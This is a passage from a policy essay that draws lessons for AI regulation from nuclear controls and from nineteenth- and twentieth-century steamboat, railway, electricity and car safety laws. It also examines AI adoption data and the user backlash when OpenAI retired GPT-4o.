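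A better way to test a comparison is to identify what made the earlier policy succeed or fail, then check whether the same mechanism is present in AI.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. For nuclear weapons, this is plutonium and enriched uranium. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

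Their claim that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials needs correcting, because low-grade uranium ore is too plentiful for anyone to control in the long run, as Ord points out. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but this could not have kept uranium from other countries permanently. The larger obstacle was separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb, which took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

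Nuclear controls depended on the fact that making bomb material took a large, expensive effort, which others could often detect. Training a leading AI model is similar in some ways, since it needs many advanced chips that only a few companies can make, but copying a finished model requires no such effort. The nuclear example therefore gives some support to controls on training but very little to controls on models whose weights are already public.

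The table applies the same test to other lessons that people draw for AI.

| Lesson from history | Mechanism | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on software fail (encryption) | People could copy the software, and foreign companies could make their own | Largely, for open-weight models; less so for a model that runs only on its provider's computers |
| Researchers can agree to pause (Asilomar) | A small community agreed on the risk and could address it with technical precautions | Not at present, because many competing developers disagree about the risks |
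| Adoption takes decades (electricity) | Owners had to replace old factories and learn new ways of working | Partly, because organisations must still change but need no new buildings |
| Disclosure should come early (tobacco) | Companies knew about harms that the public did not | Probably, because developers know more about their models than outsiders do |

The answer in the last column can change, because people sometimes create the mechanism a policy depends on. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear controls work partly because the lines between peaceful and military uses are clear. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to the level a bomb needs, but the same AI system might help design either a medicine or a nerve agent. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes how clear the nuclear lines were. She writes that most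 crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the lines lay, and that states settled them through political, legal and technical negotiation.

Engineers and diplomats might do something similar for AI. One study in Hatz's review recommends making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors could check compliance with an agreement. This work would have to start well before governments needed it. The IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Röhrlich notes that several people involved in early nuclear policy had doubted that anyone could stop the weapons from spreading.

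## How long rules took to follow steam, electricity and the motor car

Dates and death tolls can be used to test Brian Williamson's claim that regulators of steam and electricity did well to wait until dangers were visible. Good figures exist for American steamboats, while the records for railways, electricity and cars allow rougher comparisons. Britain also regulated road vehicles and electricity supply early, which gives some idea of the harm premature rules can do.

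### Steamboats

The first steamboat travelled down the Mississippi in 1811, and within twenty years every town along the river relied on steamboats for trade, according to *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019). Their boilers often exploded at or near docks. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this to the pumps that fed water to the boilers, which ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning to save time, the water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. The historian Louis Hunter put the loss of life at about 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848.

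Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and five other states passed similar laws over the next decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective" because each applied only to travel within one state. Congress was slower to act. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, the House considered a bill on high-pressure boilers, but the bill died soon after it left committee. When another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid for research instead. A team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. It disproved several popular theories, including one that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few engineers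 on the rivers knew of it.

On April 25, 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while White, relying on a steamboat directory of 1856, gives 81. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law 73 days later. The law required inspections twice a year but did not define a safe boiler. Owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. After a death, prosecutors could charge a captain with manslaughter, as they did in the 1853 federal case *United States v. Farnham*.

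Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, attributes it to seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in eight months. That toll looks high, since the data in Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The law required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and order repairs at any time. Boats had to carry safety valves, including one in a locked case to prevent tampering. Western boat owners supported the change, partly because the government would pay for the inspections.

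Langlois and colleagues compared explosions before and after each law, allowing for the growth in traffic, the age of the boats and how many people they carried. They detected an effect from the 1852 law but not from the 1838 law. Their figures imply about 47 explosions on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860, compared with about 131 if the earlier trend had continued. New equipment may explain part of the difference, since pumps that kept working while a boat was stopped and glass gauges that stayed clear under steam had become common only shortly before the law. But when Langlois and colleagues tested other dates, they found no break in the trend in 1848 or 1850 and weaker breaks in 1854 and 1856, which suggests that the law mattered.

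According to the same data, boiler explosions on the western rivers killed 1,557 people from 1839 to 1852, the fourteen years between the two laws. A stronger law in 1838 could not have saved all of them, because some of the best equipment did not yet exist. But pressure testing needed no new invention, and in 1832 Congress had rejected a bill that would have stopped crews from building up steam at the dock without enough water.

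Langlois and colleagues emphasise how much safety improved without regulation. Explosions per person-mile fell by about four fifths between the late 1820s and about 1850, as builders improved boilers and fewer boats had large groups of owners. They suggest that government-funded research may have done more for safety than the government's laws. This is a serious argument for waiting to regulate, but traffic grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so yearly deaths rose from 30 to 238 even as each journey became safer.

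Even the stronger law left gaps. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Officials also made mistakes in applying the law. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced on steamboats. Congress reorganised the inspection service in 1871.

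### Factory boilers and their insurers

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. In 1850 a boiler explosion at a workshop in Hague Street, New York, killed 67 people. Over the next half century, private inspectors did more than governments to prevent such accidents.

Boiler insurance began in Manchester, according to Fitch's 1916 paper for actuaries, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, engineers and mill owners founded an association that inspected its members' boilers but did not insure them. A company founded in 1859 offered both services. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company offered both from 1866. According to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the company's founders thought that inspection would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a reason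 to accept inspection and the company a reason to do it well.

Fitch reports that insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915, their inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects in American boilers and judged about 184,000 of them dangerous. Fitch worked in the industry and had a reason to praise it, but insurers would hardly have spent so much on inspections that did not reduce their losses.

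Insurance could not protect people near boilers whose owners did not buy it. By ASME's account, more than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, and about 100,000 were in service in 1890. That suggests at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year, two decades after the Hartford company began its work. Typical working pressures had also risen, from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Railway companies left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and Fitch found that these boilers had caused very heavy losses. The number of explosions seemed to fall only after a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, began to control how companies built and inspected the boilers.

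On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The roof and four floors collapsed, trapping workers under timbers and machinery while the building burned (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018). Fifty-eight people died. A five-member board then drafted rules for the state, including a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers. Design World dates the resulting law to 1908.

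Six years later ASME published a fuller boiler code, which gave other states a text to adopt. ASME's members had discussed uniform testing methods as early as 1885. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Engineers could agree on technical standards among themselves but needed governments to impose them on people who disagreed.

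### Railways and the Armagh disaster

British railway inspectors had good information long before they could make companies act on it. Parliament allowed officials to inspect new lines from 1840, and inspectors later investigated accidents and published recommendations, which companies could ignore.

The most important dispute was over brakes. In 1877 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, urged companies to fit continuous brakes, which act on every carriage, of a type that would come on automatically if a train broke apart. In 1878 Parliament made companies report which brakes they used. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in June 1889, after years of persuasion and disclosure, 18 per cent of rolling stock in England had no continuous brakes and another 22 per cent had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions, so about 60 per cent complied.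 On the four main Irish railways, only one engine and six vehicles had automatic brakes.

On June 12, 1889, a Sunday school excursion train carrying about 940 people stalled on a hill near Armagh. The crew decided to take the front carriages ahead and return for the rest. Uncoupling the train disabled the continuous brakes on the rear ten carriages, leaving only a hand brake and some stones to hold them. The front part then rolled back slightly and jolted the rear carriages loose. They ran about a mile and a half down the hill into the next train, and 80 people died. An automatic brake would have held the carriages in place. The inspector who investigated the disaster had told the company eleven years earlier that automatic brakes would hold detached carriages, after two parts of another of its trains collided.

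Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 79 days after the accident. The Act let the Board order companies to fit brakes that were "self-applying" if they failed (Irish Statute Book, *Power to order certain provisions to be made for public safety*). The Board could also require interlocking, which prevents conflicting signals, and the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the previous one has left. The Armagh company had used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles of line. One member of Parliament objected that railway managers understood safety better than officials did. After companies complied with the Act, serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes stopped in Britain.

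The Act came 79 days after the disaster but twelve years after the Board's circular. Disclosure had shown exactly which companies lacked safe brakes, but it had not been enough to get them fitted. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* calls the Act a watershed because railway companies had until then successfully argued that they should regulate their own operations.

In the United States, Congress first regulated railways nationally for economic reasons, creating the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to oversee railway rates. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes the commission as the first modern federal regulatory agency, staffed by experts because courts and legislatures could not handle technical questions quickly enough. Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893.

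### Electricity

Insurers responded almost immediately to electrical fires. New York's fire insurers published rules for safe wiring in 1881, a year before Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in the city, and charged less to insure buildings that met them. In 1894 insurers began to support a laboratory that tested wires, switches and other parts, and in 1898 it published a list of approved products. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on a national code in 1897. Governments later based their own rules on this private code.

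Insurers had less reason to act on the danger from overhead wires, which killed people more often than they burned buildings. In 1884 New York State ordered companies in its largest cities to put their wires underground, but the companies delayed. Several people died after touching wires in 1888 and 1889. In October 1889 a large crowd watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in a tangle of wires above a busy Manhattan street. After a legal fight with the companies, the city began to cut down dangerous lines. Most of the city's electrical system was switched off for a time, and people used candles and gas light at New Year.

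New York could do this because gas lighting was still widely available. In terms of the simple rule for deciding whether to wait, the move to electricity was still easy to reverse. Twenty years later, the same order would also have stopped lifts, trams and factories.

Commercial interests also distorted the debate over safety, but neither Edison nor the gas companies got the rules they wanted. Edison argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths indoors, and he wanted to prohibit the alternating current that his rivals sold. Gas companies also encouraged fear of electricity, even though gas lamps caused more fires and deaths.

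Rules on prices took longer than rules on safety, partly because no single accident shows that a monopoly is charging too much. As electricity companies merged or bought exclusive rights to supply a city, customers could no longer switch to another supplier. Wisconsin and New York created state commissions to regulate electricity companies in 1907, 25 years after Edison's first power station, and most other states had done the same by 1920. The companies came to favour state regulation because it protected them from competitors and city politicians.

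### Motor vehicles

American states regulated drivers long before anyone regulated the design of cars. A car killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899, the first such death recorded in the United States. Connecticut set speed limits in 1901, and other states began to require registration and driving licences. Ford introduced the cheap Model T in 1908, and by 1920 Americans owned about 9 million motor vehicles, which killed more than 10,000 people a year.

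Congress did not allow the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles until 1966, by which time about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. The lawyer Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed* the year before, accusing car companies of neglecting known dangers. The public paid more attention when General Motors admitted that it had hired investigators to look into his life. The first standards took effect in 1968.

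Driving had already become much safer. Deaths per million vehicle-miles fell from 0.182 in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. But the rate fell by only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967, then by 39 per cent over the next ten years. The new standards, better roads and the national speed limit of 1974 probably all contributed to the faster decline, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

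Steamboat explosions and car accidents posed roughly comparable risks. In the decade to 1852, boiler explosions on the western rivers killed about 0.09 people per million person-miles. Cars killed about 0.11 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s, though many cars carried more than one person. Yet Congress regulated steamboats 27 years after the first one travelled down the Mississippi, and took more than twice as long to regulate car design. This is probably because car accidents usually killed one or two people at a time, so no single accident drew national attention.

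### Two early British laws

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the best-known example of a rule made too soon. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, which Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* confirms from the Act's text. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. A law of 1861 had allowed 10 miles an hour.

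Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, repeats one writer's claim that the 1865 Locomotive Act stopped British innovation for more than 25 years. Kyprianou, in a law school blog post, calls the Act a "crushing blow" to the early car industry and describes it as an effort to protect stagecoaches and railways. But according to Public Record Office Victoria, Parliament wrote the laws for heavy steam engines that pulled agricultural and industrial loads. People feared that these engines would cause fatal accidents, frighten horses and block narrow lanes, and the reference article *Locomotive Acts* notes that all three soon happened.

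The law could have held back petrol cars for at most ten of the thirty-one years before Parliament relaxed it for light vehicles in 1896, after about a year of lobbying by the new industry. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, and such cars reached Britain in small numbers only in the early 1890s. Critics have a better case about light steam carriages, which British engineers might have developed if they could have driven them at a useful speed, though nobody knows how many would have tried.

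Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) explains that the drive from London to Brighton in November 1896 marked the start of the new Act, although many people think it celebrated the abolition of the red flag. Parliament had dropped the compulsory flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle. The real mistake was to define the regulated vehicles so broadly that a rule for heavy engines also covered light cars, which did not exist when the rule was written.

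The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 responded to towns' fear that private companies would monopolise electricity as they had gas. British companies had begun to supply electricity to the public only around 1880, as Bowers notes in *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*. The Act let the government authorise companies to dig up streets for cables, but allowed the local authority to buy them out after a fixed period. The House of Commons wanted 15 years and the House of Lords changed this to 21, according to Hansard. Investors complained that they could lose a business just as it became profitable. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and the industry began to grow substantially.

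Critics at the time were sure the Act was to blame. In September 1888 the engineer Hedges approved of a description of it as a "boa-constrictor". Gordon attacked it in *The State and Electrical Distribution*, part of a collection of essays against socialism. Later historians often agreed with these critics, and the growth after 1888 fits their account.

*The False Start*, a study of British electrification from 1880 to 1888, considers other causes. Investors had put extraordinary sums into electrical companies before the Act, and share prices collapsed in late 1882. Sir William Siemens, one of the industry's leading engineers, died unexpectedly the next year. When growth resumed, the country had few experienced electrical engineering firms, which made electrification slow and expensive. Clauses allowing towns to buy private utilities were also common by 1882, so the one in the Act was not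 an unusual threat. The Act probably discouraged some investment, but it and the financial collapse came so close together that nobody can say how much.

The Act's effects may also have lasted beyond 1888. It organised supply by local area, which encouraged small, separate systems. In the 1920s British electricity still cost more than American electricity, which came from larger power stations. In 1926 Parliament created a public board to build a national grid, and Britain caught up with the best American practice within about nine years.

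Some early rules for electricity worked well. In 1882, the same year as the Electric Lighting Act, British engineers published rules to prevent fires from electric lighting, which later became the basis of the country's wiring code. Engineers understood the danger and could revise the rules as they learned more. The Act, by contrast, required Parliament to guess how long an investor would need to earn a fair return in an industry two years old.

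### Comparing the dates

In the table, a rule is effective if it has specific standards and someone can enforce them or persuade most of the industry to follow them. Only the steamboat law has a statistical estimate of its effect. The last two rows cover the early British laws, so they give the date when Parliament relaxed each one.

| Case | First wide use | First major harm | First rule or inspection scheme | First effective rule | What prompted it |
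|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | 1810s | Fatal explosion, 1816 | Alabama law, 1826; federal law, 1838 | 1852 | A series of explosions |
| Factory boilers | 1830s | Hague Street, New York, 1850 | Manchester association, 1855; Hartford company, 1866 | Massachusetts rules, 1908 | Brockton explosion |
| British railway brakes and signals | 1830s | Death at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line, 1830 | Inspection of new lines, 1840 | 1889 | Armagh disaster |
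| US electrical wiring | 1880s | Fires, about 1881 | Insurers' rules, 1881 | National code, 1897 | Fire losses and conflicting codes |
| New York's overhead wires | 1880s | Deaths in 1888 | State law, 1884 | City action, 1889 | A lineman's public death |
| US car design | 1910s | First recorded death, 1899 | Speed limits, 1901 | 1966 | Road deaths, Nader's book and Senate hearings |
| British road vehicles | 1860s for steam engines | Feared in advance | 1861 | Relaxed in 1896 | Lobbying by the car industry |
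| British electricity supply | After 1888 | Monopoly, feared in advance | 1882 | Relaxed in 1888 | Slow growth and investors' complaints |

Disasters prompted four of the six effective rules made after harm appeared. White argues that Americans accepted the steamboat laws because they feared sudden, random death, not because they had changed their minds about government. Hunter likewise thought legislators responded more to the shock of disasters close to home than to total losses.

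But a disaster does not guarantee a rule. The *Sultana* killed more people than any other steamboat explosion, but ASME says the country was too preoccupied after the Civil War to investigate fully. In 1868, runaway wagons hit a train at Abergele in Wales, killing 33 people, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway*. Parliament did not make automatic brakes compulsory for another 21 years.

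A quick response does not guarantee a good rule. Congress legislated 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded and Parliament 79 days after Armagh, but only Parliament's law worked. British inspectors had spent twelve years specifying what a safe brake must do, and many companies had already fitted one. In 1838 few people understood why boilers exploded, and Congress gave inspectors no test to apply. The comparison supports waiting to impose a rule until people know what works, but only if someone does the research and drafts the standard in the meantime.

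Rules made after a disaster also tend to protect people like its victims. An early version of the 1889 British bill would have required safer couplings that let railway workers separate wagons without stepping between them. Ministers dropped these clauses because companies opposed them and time was short. Yet railway work was far more dangerous than railway travel. In the United States around 1900, ten railway employees died for every passenger who died.

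Insurers and engineers acted before the state on factory boilers and electrical wiring, where accidents destroyed insured property and inspectors could find the cause. Insurers did much less about overhead wires or locomotive boilers. If AI follows the same pattern, insurers may set useful standards for ordinary business losses. They would have less reason to act on harms to people who have no claim against the insured company, or on rare catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover.

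The remedies in these cases also cost much less than giving up the technology. Owners could add a gauge to a boiler, an automatic brake to a train or a seat belt to a car and keep using them. More people died because the rules came late, but regulation was still possible. This gives some support to waiting to regulate AI harms that a developer can fix with a software update, but little where the only remedy is to withdraw a model that people depend on or have already copied.

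The table is a poor basis for a forecast. In the six cases that began with harm, the first effective rule came 36, 58, 59, 16, 1 and 67 years after the first major harm, an average of about 40. Leaving out the two electrical cases raises the average to 55. Starting the count with the Board of Trade's circular for railways and with 1920 for cars lowers the average of all six to 28. The cases are also not a random sample. They come from two countries, and they are well known partly because a dramatic accident or a long delay made them memorable. They also influenced one another, since the steamboat laws became a precedent for later federal regulation.

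The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, fourteen years after automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash but less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

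## How fast people and institutions come to depend on AI systems

How hard it would be to withdraw AI depends on whether people could go back to their earlier methods, as New Yorkers went back to gas light in 1889. Adoption surveys instead measure how many people use AI at all. They count as users both a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a company that has laid off its translators and rebuilt its procedures around AI. The person would hardly miss AI, but the company might need years to recover from losing it.

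### Use in 2026, compared with computers and the internet

About 62 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). Their quarterly survey counts anyone who says they use it, at work or elsewhere.

The same economists compared generative AI with earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), counting from each technology's first mass-market product. For generative AI this was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. About two years later, nearly 40 per cent of adults used generative AI. The internet took two years to reach about 20 per cent, and the personal computer took three. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*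 quotes their explanation that people took up generative AI faster at home, probably because it was cheaper and easier to carry around. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

The lead is much smaller at work. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, cites census figures showing that 24.6 per cent of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared. Quality Digest reports that 37.4 per cent used generative AI for work in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. But the AI figure includes occasional users, while people who had a computer at work in 1984 probably used it often.

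In the second quarter of 2026, 52 per cent of American workers used AI in their jobs, but only 30 per cent used it frequently and 15 per cent daily, according to a Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Frequent use of AI is a little more common among workers than computer use was in 1984, and computer use at work then took thirteen years to double.

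Growth has also been uneven. In late November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1 to 12.6 per cent in the year to August 2025. In another survey, the share of Americans using it at work at all fell from 46 per cent in June 2025 to 37 per cent in September. Most later figures show growth again. In Gallup's surveys, daily use at work rose from 13 to 15 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026.

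A smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. Between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used it from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older census figures are not comparable, because the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about use in any business function. The reported share rose from 10 per cent in September 2025 to 17.3 per cent that November, probably mostly because of the new wording.

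Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own adoption. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In 2023 they overestimated how fast use would grow. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed tracking adoption to check their view that diffusion is slow. If the forecasts stay accurate, they would give governments about six months' notice of a surge in ordinary business use.

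### From occasional use to reorganised work

Nearly 90 per cent of Americans who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Daily users are therefore about 15 per cent of working-age adults. Some people also use AI without choosing to. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

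At work, people use AI in many jobs but for few of their tasks. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 14,000 workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used generative AI for. In four fifths of occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70 per cent. Among workers who perform a given task, the share using AI for it reaches half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

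These figures suggest that withdrawing generative AI would still be manageable for most work. For every task in the survey, at least three workers in ten do it without generative AI. If AI disappeared, they could keep some of the work going and teach others, though many may not work for the same employers as the people who would need their help.

People's ability to work without AI may decline. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but applying it to further tasks is then easy. If so, people will rely on AI more heavily even if the number of users stops growing.

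Few organisations have reorganised their work around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. Eighteen per cent of firms used AI, and these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Of the firms that used it, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with their tasks. Only 2 per cent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, only 10 per cent of those the bureau approached, and the rest may differ.

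Employees' reports are similar. In February 2026, only about one in ten workers at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how they collaborate or in the mental effort their work takes.

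Among small businesses, AI use can be much more common than full integration. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for business owners. In August 2026, 86 per cent of them used AI, but only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These graduates probably adopt new tools earlier than most business owners do.

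In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78 per cent of small businesses that used AI nevertheless said that limiting access to it would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, and slower growth is much milder than being unable to operate. Still, owners who expect restrictions to hurt their profits have a reason to oppose them, which is how an industry's political influence usually begins to grow.

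Some organisations may not know how much they rely on AI. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19 per cent of small-business workers surveyed said adoption at their workplace came mostly from employees trying tools on their own, while only 11 per cent said their organisation had directed it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Such an owner could not easily list what the business would have to replace if a model disappeared.

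### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o provided some evidence of what people do when they lose a model, which surveys of use cannot show. Many people had used GPT-4o for conversation and emotional support as well as for work.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and kept it as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu,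 2026). Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API.

Protesters gave both practical and emotional reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13 per cent of the posts showed dependence on the model for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. About 27 per cent showed emotional attachment, for instance by describing the model as a friend. Six per cent showed both kinds of reliance, and most showed neither.

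Lai also argues that being denied a choice turned private complaints into a public campaign about users' rights. Lai's evidence is that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. This is a weak test, because people who talk about losing a choice are already close to talking about a right to choose. The posts also cannot show which idea came first.

Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. The table shows what people asked for in the 27,560 posts that made a demand. One post could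 make several demands.

| What users asked for | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanations from OpenAI, and responsibility for its decisions | 46% |
| Continued or restored access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in how the model behaved, such as switching models during a conversation | 21% |
| More control over which model they used | 20% |
| An end to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
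| Recognition of the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, or a copy to run independently | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

More posts asked for explanations than for access, which suggests that OpenAI could have reduced some of the anger by communicating better, without keeping the model. Fewer posts asked for a longer notice period, though customers who build products on a model often need notice more than people who chat with it. The percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder, and not the coding of demands. Each account published about ten posts on average, so a few very active people could strongly influence the results.

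Attachment may also vary between language communities. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours after the August withdrawal, and found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. The English figure is higher than Lai's 27 per cent, although both studies drew mainly on X in the same week. The result therefore depends a good deal on which posts researchers collect and what they count as attachment.

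Naito concludes that people's attachment to an AI system shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change it. People who regard a model as a companion may resent even a safety update as the loss of someone close. This plausibly extends the usual account of entrenchment, which focuses on investment, standards and skills. But Naito measured how people reacted to a company's product decision and did not ask them whether they would accept regulation.

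Later events partly contradict Naito's conclusion. According to Wu, posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, yet OpenAI went ahead. The protests had delayed the full withdrawal by about six months. Such a delay could still do damage if a company or government were withdrawing a model because it was harmful.

These studies cannot show how many users depended on GPT-4o. Users who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to post under a protest hashtag, and some who felt the loss deeply may have said nothing in public. Lai acknowledges that the 381 accounts may not represent users as a whole. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that would still be several hundred thousand people. The figure understates demand because people on the free plan could not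 choose GPT-4o.

### Whether the newer models had lost something

Many protesters complained that the replacements were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this complaint by giving the same scripted conversations to GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model went through every scenario five times, giving ten replies each time, for 2,100 replies in total. An automated tool scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

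| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newer models recognised danger more reliably but were more willing to give advice that is better left to professionals. Both differences were statistically significant, while the differences in empathy could be due to chance. The largest gap was in a conversation with a self-harming child, where GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The three models did not differ significantly on an overall score that combined all six measures.

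The finding about empathy does not show that the protesters were wrong. The researchers used their own scoring tool, which relies on an AI model's judgment and may miss differences in tone that people notice. Ten scripted messages cannot reproduce a relationship built over months. Keeman and Keeman also did not test the full GPT-5, which many users moved to after losing GPT-4o in August 2025.

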